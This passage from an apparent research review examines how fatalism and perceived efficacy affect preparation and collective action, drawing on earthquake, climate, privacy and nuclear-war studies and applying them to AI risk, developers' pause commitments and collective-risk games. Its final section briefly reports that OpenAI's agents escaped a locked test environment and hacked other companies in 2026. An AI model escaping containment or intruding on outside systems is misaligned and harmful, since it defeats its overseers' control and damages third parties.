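Hurnen and McClure (1997), in *The Effect of Increased Earthquake Knowledge on Perceived Preventability of Earthquake Damage*, came closer to testing a practical remedy. They gave residents of Tawa, a Wellington suburb, 15 questions about what makes buildings fail, then explained the correct answers to each person. Before and after this, 96 people rated how preventable earthquake damage was on a five-point scale. The average rose from 3.4 to 4.0 for damage and loss of life in general, and from 2.7 to 3.5 for damage to buildings.

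The study had no control group, and people answered the same questions again right after a researcher had corrected them, so some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Hurnen and McClure did not check whether anyone prepared more after the lesson. Before the lesson, residents who thought damage could be prevented had prepared no more than the rest (correlations of −0.05 and −0.11), while those who knew more about earthquakes had prepared slightly more (0.21).

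The wording of the questions may partly explain this. One asked how likely it was that "something could have been done" to prevent the damage in recent earthquakes, without saying by whom. A resident could answer "highly likely" while thinking of building regulations and still see no reason to store water. Hurnen and McClure similarly suggested that people may see preparation as the government's job.

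A version of McClure's experiment would be easy to run for AI. One news story could describe advanced AI as a single force about to sweep over everyone, and another could report that one company's model helped testers plan an attack while a rival's model refused. If people reason about AI as they do about earthquakes, the second story should make misuse look more preventable. The comparison is harder to make for loss of control, because if every developer uses similar methods and none of them works, there is no successful system to contrast with the failures.

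### Too late for the climate

People can accept that a danger is real and still think it is too late to act. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* classed 11.1% of people aged 50 and over in England as aware of the risk but fatalistic, almost twice the 5.8% who dismissed it. More information about how bad climate change will be is unlikely to help the fatalistic group.

Mayer and Smith's *Unstoppable climate change* (2019) used two international surveys with more than 50,000 respondents in 48 countries to examine whether fatalism holds back action. People who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay. Mayer and Smith recommend describing climate change as difficult but solvable.

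The surveys are large and span several countries, so the link is unlikely to be specific to one country. But they don't show that fatalism came first, and they measure willingness to pay, which is only an intention.

Whether fatalism stops people preparing also depends on what they think is beyond control. *Attitudes to climate change risk*, a study of British opinion between 2012 and 2020, used the statement "Climate change is beyond control, it's too late to do anything about it." Someone who agrees may mean that nobody can now stop the warming, and may buy flood boards for that reason. People normally see earthquakes this way, as something they can't stop but can prepare for.

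### Data that seem already lost

Digital privacy is probably the closest technological parallel to AI. In both cases a few large companies run systems that most people don't understand and find hard to avoid. Researchers have long puzzled over the "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about their personal data but do little to protect it.

One explanation is that they have given up. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that companies encourage it through routine practices and benefit from it. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) proposed the related idea of "privacy cynicism", in which people who distrust online services and feel powerless against them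 come to see protecting their data as pointless.

The survey evidence only partly fits these theories about why people do nothing. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a study of privacy cynicism among German internet users. Many felt powerless and distrustful, but resignation was the least common part of their cynicism. People who worried more about privacy did more to protect it, so the study found no privacy paradox. People can apparently feel that companies hold all the power and still take precautions, such as declining cookies. Users with better internet skills were less cynical, but they did not trust the companies more.

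However, *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), which applies the idea of resignation to cars that record their drivers, cites a 2020 finding that people who know more about privacy feel more powerless. Both results can be true if skills give people something to do, while awareness alone only shows them the size of the problem.

Draper and Turow's argument about companies may also apply to AI. A developer that describes ever more powerful AI as inevitable may make the public feel that objecting is useless, whether or not it means to. But people have less reason to think they are too late with AI, because a catastrophe has not happened yet, whereas data that a company already holds are hard to get back.

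### Cause, excuse or accurate report?

Believing that nothing would help may lead people to prepare less. Some people may instead fail to prepare for another reason, such as laziness or fear, and then say that nothing would help because it sounds better. Fatalists may also be right, because people with little money or influence often have few useful things they can do.

*Exploring Farmers' Climate Change Perceptions and Adaptation Intentions* describes a group of Austrian farmers as "climate change fatalists", who did not intend to adapt to the changing climate. They either knew of no effective measures or thought the established ones useless or too expensive, and they held the government and consumers responsible for acting. It is hard to tell whether these reasons were excuses. The farmers also ran small farms that they did not expect to survive, so they may simply have been describing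 their financial situation.

Interviews in Iran point more clearly to a lack of options. In *Challenges of community participation in health emergency and disaster risk management*, one participant blamed apathy on people having no effective way to voice their concerns. In *Behavioral, Normative and Control Beliefs about Earthquake Preparedness*, Iranian interviewees mentioned fate as an obstacle to preparing for earthquakes, but also money and living in an apartment.

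Researchers can mistake religious belief for fatalism too. On the Indonesian island of Nias, according to *Knowledge, attitude, and practices of tsunami-prone communities*, 60.4% of people looked to God to prevent deaths in a tsunami, and only 3.9% to individuals. Yet 91% thought an early warning system was very important for reducing casualties, so most people there evidently thought precautions could help.

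A lack of options can produce a link between fatalism and inaction even if fatalism has no effect. Suppose a town has 100 tenants and 100 homeowners. Half the owners have strengthened their homes against earthquakes, but only 10% of the tenants have, because most landlords won't allow it. Sixty of the tenants and 20 of the owners are fatalists, and within each group fatalists prepare as often as everyone else. Then 16 of the 80 fatalists have prepared, or 20%, compared with 44 of the 120 others, or 37%. A survey that didn't record home ownership would seem to show that fatalism nearly halves preparation.

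Better studies could separate the three explanations, because each predicts something different.

| Test | If fatalism causes inaction | If it excuses inaction | If it reflects a lack of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince a random group that precautions work, and change nothing else | They prepare more | They prepare no more than before | They prepare no more, because they still can't |
| Give a random group the means to prepare, without any arguments | Fatalists leave the help unused | If people prepare, their fatalism fades afterwards | Fatalism fades when the help arrives, and people prepare |
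| Follow the same people for years | Fatalism comes before inaction | Inaction comes before fatalism | Both follow a loss of money or influence |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. A tenant may be right that they can't strengthen the building but wrong to conclude that storing water is also pointless.

The laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence that fatalism causes inaction. When Hiroto's instructions changed what people believed about the task, those people became worse at escaping a noise they could have stopped. Some dogs stayed put even after the researchers removed the barrier and gave them an easy way out. But these experiments tested responses to noise and shocks over minutes or days. McClure's experiments dealt with a real danger. They show that a few paragraphs can change how preventable people think it is, but not whether people then prepare.

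Seebauer and Babcicky's Austrian flood survey found hardly any effect of fatalism on preparing, or of preparing on fatalism. This is slight evidence against the ideas that fatalism stops people preparing and that people use it as an excuse for not preparing. The evidence is slight because so few households changed during the study.

Lack of money is not the whole explanation, at least in Tawa. Hurnen and McClure point out that the suburb was fairly wealthy and that some of the preparations on their checklist were cheap. None of the studies of people described here gave a random group the means to prepare and then measured whether their fatalism changed, which would be the best way to tell whether fatalism comes from a real lack of options.

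Fatalism probably stops some people preparing, but likely fewer than the surveys suggest. Few people can do much about AI risks alone, so a lack of options may explain more of the inaction over AI than over earthquakes. Even so, many people who have good reason to feel powerless may wrongly conclude that nobody else can help. For example, a voter who has written to a legislator three times without a reply has learned something about their own influence, but very little about whether a regulator could make AI safer.

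## Does control work differently when only joint action can reduce the threat?

A homeowner who fits flood boards keeps some water out whatever the neighbours do, but nobody can prevent a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe alone. Effort against such a threat makes sense only if people expect others to act too, so findings about cigarettes and seat belts may not apply.

Confidence in one's own abilities is a poor guide to who will take part in joint action, because lack of ability seldom stops people. Almost any adult can sign a petition, but they can't judge whether it will achieve anything from how much control they feel over their own life. In 1983 Bert Klandermans reviewed 30 studies that compared people's locus of control with their social and political activism. Nineteen found no link. Five found that people with an internal locus were more active, four found them less active, and two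 had contradictory data.

Schatz (1991), in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, cites this review and argues that researchers had asked about control too generally. A belief should predict an action better when both concern the same issue. Several studies of nuclear war support this. In one from 1989, people who believed they could reduce the nuclear threat were more likely to sign a disarmament petition later, while a general belief that they could influence politics made no clear difference. By the same logic, someone who feels effective on a parish council may still feel helpless about AI.

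### Trusting the movement, doubting one's own part

People are more likely to join a group that they expect to win, even though it needs them less. Other psychologists had explained this by saying that people join out of loyalty or anger, without calculating. In *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas kept the idea that people calculate but added participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution matters.

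Suppose three people are asked to spend an evening a week on a campaign for AI inspections. Ann thinks the campaign will win with or without her. Bilal thinks it will lose. Carla thinks it might win, and she is the only member who lives in an undecided legislator's district. Only Carla has a good reason to join. News that 50,000 people have joined might persuade Bilal, but it would give Ann another reason to stay home. Ann would be more likely to join if she were given a job that nobody else is doing.

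Schatz tested a similar distinction on 390 psychology students at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Some rated statements about what they could do themselves, for example that "I can help to change the way things are run" by signing petitions. Others rated the same statements without the "I". Depending on the questionnaire, the statements concerned government in general or one of three issues: nuclear war, the environment and cuts to the university's budget. The students also reported how often they had done 16 kinds of political activity in the past six months.

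Students agreed more strongly that people could influence an issue (3.74 out of 5, on average) than that they personally could (3.47). Across the three issues, activism was more closely linked to students' belief in their own influence than to their belief in people's influence. But the nuclear results were borderline, with only 32 students in each of the two groups, and the budget results showed no such difference. When the statements were about influencing government in general, belief in people's influence predicted political activism better than belief in one's own.

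Schatz's personal statements don't quite measure participative efficacy, because a student could read "I can help" as a claim about acting alone. People also may not sharply separate belief in their own efficacy from belief in the group's. In a 1990 study that Schatz cites, individual efficacy correlated with antinuclear activity at 0.31 and collective efficacy at 0.29, and the two correlated with each other at 0.77. So participative efficacy is a convincing answer to the puzzle in theory, but there is only modest evidence that it drives action separately from belief in the group's efficacy.

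### Efficacy compared with other motives

Control is only one of the reasons people join a protest or campaign. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 samples to compare efficacy with identity, meaning how strongly people identify with a disadvantaged group or a movement, and with injustice, meaning the perception or feeling that the group is being treated unfairly.

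Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added morality, which includes moral conviction (the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong). Their online supplement separates what people did from what they intended or supported. The table gives the average correlations with collective action.

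| Motive | 2008, all measures | 2021, intentions and support | 2021, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Morality | Not included | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Efficacy predicts what people say they will do about as well as the other motives do, but it predicts their behaviour less well. Its correlation with intentions is 0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variation between people. Its correlation with behaviour is 0.24, which accounts for about 6%. Identity and injustice are also more weakly correlated with behaviour than with intentions. Morality is not, but its figure for behaviour rests on only ten results, compared with 48 for efficacy.

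The motives also overlap, since people who identify with a movement tend to think it can succeed. To estimate what each motive adds, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears used 27 samples that measured all three. Efficacy and injustice each had a coefficient of 0.28, and identity had one of 0.21. Efficacy accounted for only about 0.05 of identity's 0.34 link with action. Belonging to a group therefore seems to motivate people mostly in ways other than making them optimistic.

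Much of this research concerns groups with a grievance, such as women facing discrimination or students facing higher fees. Efficacy mattered more when the grievance was new and specific, such as a tax or a wind farm (0.39), than when it was built into society (0.25). Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears had expected this, because people facing an entrenched disadvantage have stronger opponents and fewer resources. The difference became borderline once they allowed for the type of study.

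AI risk doesn't fit neatly into either category. A proposed local data centre is much like a proposed wind farm. Reducing the risk of catastrophe looks more like tackling an entrenched problem, because it means changing how a rich industry works in several countries, although the people in danger include the industry's own staff. Efficacy may therefore matter less to a campaign about catastrophe than to one about the data centre. Agostini and van Zomeren found that all four motives also extended to members of advantaged groups who act in solidarity with others.

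It is less clear that efficacy causes the action. In the 2008 analysis, the studies that allowed a causal interpretation gave an average correlation of 0.36, the same as the rest. But in the 2021 supplement, only seven of 216 results on efficacy allowed one, and they averaged 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.54. Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020) noted in *Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally* that nobody had yet tested the 2008 model's causal assumptions by following people over time. Taking part may also build confidence, because someone who has joined a march of 100,000 people has seen what the group can do.

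### Can conviction replace hope?

Some people campaign because they think it would be wrong not to, whatever their chance of success. If moral conviction can motivate people in place of hope, a movement against AI risk could survive long periods in which success looks unlikely.

The 2021 results are encouraging on this point but don't settle it. In Agostini and van Zomeren's model, morality still had a direct link with action (0.18) after they accounted for identity, efficacy and injustice. But roughly a quarter of morality's total link with action ran through efficacy, because people with strong moral views also tend to think their side can win. The average protester in these studies is therefore unlikely to have had strong convictions but no hope of winning.

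The model also adds the motives together, so it assumes that conviction makes the same difference to hopeful and hopeless people. That may be wrong. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren (2018) reported that group efficacy predicted collective action only when hope was high, and the effect of conviction might depend on hope in a similar way. To find out, researchers would have to record what people do when they expect to lose, and compare those with strong convictions to those with weak ones.

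People who act on principle are also less easily deterred by the thought that their own part doesn't matter. Ann may think the campaign will win without her and still feel she shouldn't leave the work to others. Conviction can probably keep a committed minority going. But a campaign that needs millions of letters will have to recruit many people with weaker convictions, who are more likely to ask whether the letters will achieve anything.

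### Preventable or survivable?

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for AI catastrophe. It could kill vast numbers of people, citizens can prevent it only by influencing governments, and nobody can learn from experience of a full-scale one. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments on how Americans responded to the threat.

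One of them was Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw's 1983 study of antinuclear activists, survivalists and members of the public in Chicago. Tyler and McGraw asked participants how likely nuclear war was, whether anyone could prevent it, whether people could survive it and who was responsible for it. They also measured participants' sense of control over politics and over their lives in general. The table combines their results for the activists and survivalists with Fiske's summary of the wider public.

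| Group | Can people prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes, by acting together | No | Wrote to representatives, gave money to campaigns |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food and water, planned evacuations |
| General public | Little sign that they expected their own actions to matter | Mostly no | Usually nothing |

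Both active groups thought they could do something, but they had different things in mind. Survivalists had a low sense of political efficacy and didn't think they had much control over their lives in general. They blamed the danger on historical forces and reported little worry, although they thought war fairly likely. Anyone who asked them only whether war was preventable would have classed them as fatalists, even though they were taking costly precautions.

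AI risks leave less scope for survivalism. Stored food and good masks might help a household through a pandemic started with AI's help, but they would be little use against AI systems that people could no longer control. People who think governments will fail therefore have fewer ways to stay active than such people had in the 1980s.

Fiske also describes "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and could not be prevented, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They were active, but their work wasn't aimed at preventing war.

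Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) applied protection motivation theory to antinuclear action, measuring people's intentions to take part and the beliefs that the theory treats as causes. People were more willing to act if they thought nuclear war was both likely and severe. They were also more willing if they felt politically capable and believed that political action works. These two beliefs are the political versions of self-efficacy and response efficacy. So the theory can describe joint action, provided that the questions are about politics rather than protecting oneself.

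Not every study finds that efficacy matters. *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (2000) measured people's attitudes, sense of efficacy and expected support from others, then gave them several chances to take antinuclear action. Only attitudes predicted their intentions and actions. Measuring action is a stricter test than asking about intentions, and the result fits the weaker correlations with behaviour in the meta-analyses.

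Ignorance and indifference don't easily explain the public's inaction on nuclear war. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most did nothing beyond voicing that support. Low political efficacy is one likely reason, but Fiske points out that most people do very little about any political issue. In a 1987 article, *People's reactions to nuclear war*, Fiske warned psychologists who were active on the issue not to assume that other people shared their views. AI risk researchers could make the same mistake by treating ordinary political inactivity as a special kind of despair.

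### Viewers of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. It showed the danger in detail but not what citizens could do about it. The broadcast was therefore a national test of the concern that people give up when they are shown a threat without a remedy.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it, how likely they thought it was, and whether they expected or wanted to survive it. They also asked whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent a war, and whether they intended to take any.

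After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a war, and fewer expected or wanted to survive one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take antinuclear action, especially if they had watched the film. Perhaps a much greater sense of urgency outweighed a modest loss of confidence. This is evidence against the idea that a frightening message always backfires if it lowers people's sense of control.

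Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around the film, but other events could have contributed, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Even the fall in confidence is uncertain, because Fiske's earlier review reports that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy.

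Intentions didn't turn into much political action either. According to Fiske, people did not flood the White House, Congress or the newspapers with letters or calls. They did ring an antinuclear telephone line and contact groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information. Within several weeks they were thinking about nuclear war no more than before. If a campaign group had given callers something to do in those weeks, some of them might have stayed involved.

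An experiment by McClenney and colleagues compared messages about nuclear arms control that aimed to frighten people, to increase their sense of efficacy or simply to inform them. Men who got the frightening message were less likely to act than men who got either of the others, while women who got it were more likely to act. The researchers attributed this to the way men learn to respond to fear, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result. A related dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found that people's sense of power over political events directly affected their intentions. Neither result shows that a message about efficacy worked better than plain information.

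### Carrying on after defeat

Most of these studies measured people once, or twice within a few weeks, but a campaign against AI risk may have to last for decades. Some evidence suggests that political intentions can endure. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears cite a study of Dutch farmers whose intentions to join demonstrations and blockades were good predictors of whether they took part two years later. But that does not show what happens to people after their collective action fails.

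*If it matters for the group then it matters to me* comes closer. It followed a community sample of activists who opposed the Iraq war. At first, those who identified more strongly as activists were more willing to protest, partly because they thought protest would achieve the group's goals. After the movement failed to get the troops withdrawn, these activists gave less weight to influencing the government when they judged the movement's success.

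This change of aim could be sensible, since a movement that can't change this year's policy may still recruit members and shift public opinion for next time. It could also be a way to avoid admitting defeat. Either way, it helps explain how people carry on when their original reason for acting has weakened. Experienced activists may also have other reasons to continue, such as friendships within the movement.

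In a campaign against AI risk, the same change could keep members active without lowering the risk. Suppose a group fails to get an inspection law and decides that its real achievement was to bring people together. Its members may go on meeting for years, but the meetings are a precaution only if they still do something to lower the risk.

Activists also leave because they are exhausted. In 2019 Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising published interviews with 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out. The causes they identified included the strain of the work and infighting and marginalisation within the movement. The interviews can't show how common burnout is, or how many people leave because they have stopped believing in success. But they suggest that a movement can lose members who still think it could win. Telling these people that their work matters would not help much if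 the problem is how their colleagues treat them.

Success can also shrink a movement. American activism against nuclear weapons faded after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traces the quiet period up to 1980. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the superpowers kept building weapons. A first AI law could have a similar effect if people took it to mean that someone now had the problem under control. Campaigners would then lose the supporters they needed to make sure the law was enforced.

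### When peaceful action looks hopeless

Fatalists generally take part in collective action less than people who feel they have influence. Anspach and Draguljic cite studies from several decades and different cultures that found this. But most such research concerns peaceful action, such as petitions and marches, and people who lose faith in petitions may turn to more extreme action.

Tausch and colleagues (2011) studied this possibility among German students who opposed tuition fees, Indian Muslims and British Muslims. They distinguished normative action, which stays within society's accepted rules, from non-normative action, which breaks them and may be violent. People who thought their group could succeed were more willing to take normative action but less supportive of non-normative action. Tausch and colleagues suggested that people with little hope of success may feel they have nothing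 to lose.

The finding is limited to what people supported or said they would do, and very few people who support illegal tactics ever use them. It is also a correlation, so people who already favoured extreme tactics may have talked down the peaceful ones to justify themselves. Nor does it show how many hopeless people turn to extreme action and how many take no action.

The 2021 meta-analysis doesn't show the same reversal. Efficacy correlated with action at 0.31 when the measure of action included violence and at 0.37 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But some of the measures that included violence also included peaceful acts, and a positive link with the peaceful acts could hide a negative link with the violent ones. Morality correlated much more weakly with action when the measure included violence (0.19, compared with 0.37), which gives little support to the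 fear that moral conviction mainly leads to violence.

Part of the disagreement may arise because researchers ask about different beliefs. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* separates group efficacy from the belief that a particular kind of action works. Someone can think that marches are useless but that sabotage would succeed. That person scores low on a question about peaceful campaigning, though a sense of control still partly motivates them. Someone else may expect both to fail and support sabotage out of anger.

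Telling people that an AI catastrophe is close and that every lawful effort to prevent it has failed will probably leave most of them passive. It might also lead a few to consider attacking laboratories or researchers. Such attacks would be wrong in themselves and could wreck the trust companies and governments need to agree on safety measures.

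## Do organisations keep precautions that they think cannot work alone?

An AI developer can do far more about the risk than an individual citizen can, but the effect of much of what it does also depends on others. If it holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one a week later, the danger is delayed by only a week. Managers who expect this may see no point in delaying. Researchers have rarely studied whether such beliefs make organisations drop precautions, and most of the existing work is old and concerns other industries.

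### Managers who expect to beat the odds

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) describes how executives think about risk, drawing mainly on Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and on a larger study of Canadian and American ones. The executives paid little attention to probabilities. They expected to reduce a risk through skill, better information or more effort, rather than treating it as fixed. They also insisted that taking risks is different from gambling, because a good manager changes the odds instead of accepting them. Promotion may feed this confidence. Companies promote people whose risks have paid off, including some who were merely lucky, and their past successes then seem to prove their skill.

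Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasons in much the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is reasonable, because a developer decides how to train and test its models. But a developer's belief that it can make AI safe is also one of its reasons for building AI, whereas a homeowner's faith in flood boards doesn't make floods more likely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't make AI safe. So the same belief supports both Anthropic's precautions and the AI development that makes them necessary.

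Torbjørn Rundmo and Andrew Hale looked at fatalism directly in *Managers' Attitudes Towards Safety and Accident Prevention* (2003), a questionnaire study of about 200 managers in a Norwegian industrial company. Managers who were less fatalistic about accidents, and felt less powerless to prevent them, tended to report both stronger intentions to work on safety and doing more of it. All of them worked for one firm and described their own conduct, and a manager who skips safety inspections has a motive to call accidents unavoidable. The finding also may not apply to precautions that depend on other organisations, because a factory can prevent most of its accidents without help from its competitors.

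*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that when an organisation feels threatened, its leaders take in less information, decisions move to the top, and people fall back on what they already do well. This helps if the threat is familiar but hurts if it is new. An AI company might therefore build and release models even faster if it feared losing to a rival, or tighten its existing safety procedures if it feared a disaster, so the theory doesn't clearly predict either. The paper synthesises earlier research and presents no new data.

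None of these studies covers a manager who trusts the company's own engineers but thinks their caution is useless because of what other companies will do. Economists and biologists have studied that problem with games.

### Paying into a common account

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed one for *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. It has four rules:

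1. Six students each receive €40.
2. In each of ten rounds, every student anonymously pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group then sees what each player paid.
3. If the account reaches €120 by the end, all six keep whatever they have left.
4. If it falls short, they risk losing everything they have left. Nobody gets any payments back in either case.

The researchers varied the risk of loss, with ten groups at each level. Paying a fair share costs each student €20.

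| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What each student keeps if all pay €20 | What each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the groups did well to keep their money. When it was 90%, paying would have left everyone five times better off than if nobody paid, yet half the groups still failed to reach the €120 target. Each student's best choice depends on what the others will do. A student who expects the others to pay nothing should also pay nothing, because even the full €40 would leave the account €80 short. But if the others are expected to pay €100 in total, the student should pay the last €20 when the risk is 90%.

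Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made the game harder in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten could first propose a joint target and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding. When players knew they needed 150 tokens to prevent a disaster, most groups contributed enough. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain. In a 2014 follow-up, they varied the width of this range and found that groups behaved very differently once the uncertainty was small enough.

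Suppose three AI developers could prevent a catastrophe by delaying their next models for six months in total. Each month of delay costs the delaying company £1 billion, and the catastrophe would cost each company £5 billion. If two of them delay for two months each, the third can spend £2 billion to avoid losing £5 billion, so it should delay too. If the other two do nothing, preventing the catastrophe would cost the third £6 billion, which is more than it would lose. So each company does best by doing what it expects the others to do.

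Now suppose that nobody knows how much delay is enough, and that any whole number of months from one to 12 is equally likely. Each extra month then raises the chance of safety by one-twelfth. This is worth about £420 million to the company that waits, but waiting costs it £1 billion, so every company does best by not waiting, whatever the others do. Yet the same month is worth £1.25 billion to the three companies together, and all would gain by sharing a full year's delay at £4 billion each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the developers' situation in July.

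Uncertainty about the threshold also weakens the claim that waiting alone is futile. A lone company that waits two months achieves nothing if the threshold is known to be six, but if the threshold is unknown, its wait has a one-in-six chance of being enough. That chance isn't worth the cost to a company that counts only its own £5 billion, but it could easily be worth it if the catastrophe would also kill people outside the industry.

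The students in the experiments played for small sums, and their failures harmed only themselves. An AI company that carries on while its rivals wait may take their customers, a temptation the students did not face. But a government can fine a company for breaking an agreement, and the experiments had no such penalty.

### "If we stop, others will continue"

A developer who says this may be confident that it can stop, but it doubts that stopping would reduce the risk (response efficacy). The strength of the argument depends on the precaution.

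Suppose four companies sell models that could help someone design a pathogen. If criminals look for the model with the weakest safeguards, a company that strengthens its own achieves nothing until the other three do the same. If criminals mostly use whichever model they already have, each company that acts removes about a quarter of the danger. Protecting a model from thieves or preventing it from breaking into other people's computers works even better alone, at least against the harm that model would do. Delaying a model to give society time to prepare is the hardest precaution to defend taking alone, since the extra time ends when the first rival releases a similar model.

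### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

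A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A lone pause could therefore increase the risk, as well as failing to reduce it. Anthropic gave up the promise because it forecast this situation, which it says had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

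Anthropic (2026) explained the revision more fully when it announced it. It said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

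That third reason concerns ability, or self-efficacy, and explains only part of the change. A company that can't protect a model from a foreign intelligence service can still decline to train it, and the original policy required a pause in that case. Anthropic's inability to build the safeguards on its own explains why it stopped promising them, but the argument about rivals is needed to explain why it stopped promising to pause.

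The tests left Anthropic with an uncertainty much like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Better models appeared before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

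The policy replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly meaning models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
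| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the situation that prompted the revision, a close race against a company with weak protections. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, though it writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. These commitments make Anthropic's restraint conditional on restraint by others. A group of companies with such commitments can succeed, but only if one is willing to go first or they can all commit at once.

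The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a harsher view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic's account also contains evidence that a company can influence its rivals by acting alone. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish theirs. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and considers the effect very strong. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice.

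Setting an example can work well even if a lone pause would not lead rivals to pause. This is probably because a rival sacrifices little by publishing a framework and can use it to attract recruits, whereas it might lose its place in the race by pausing. Examples of undemanding precautions spreading therefore do not show how rivals would respond to one that requires a large sacrifice.

### What the developers did in 2026

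On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its training. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week later. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down. They wanted to raise the response efficacy of slowing down before anyone had to do it.

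OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future", so the endorsement required no sacrifice that month. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Altman was talking at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

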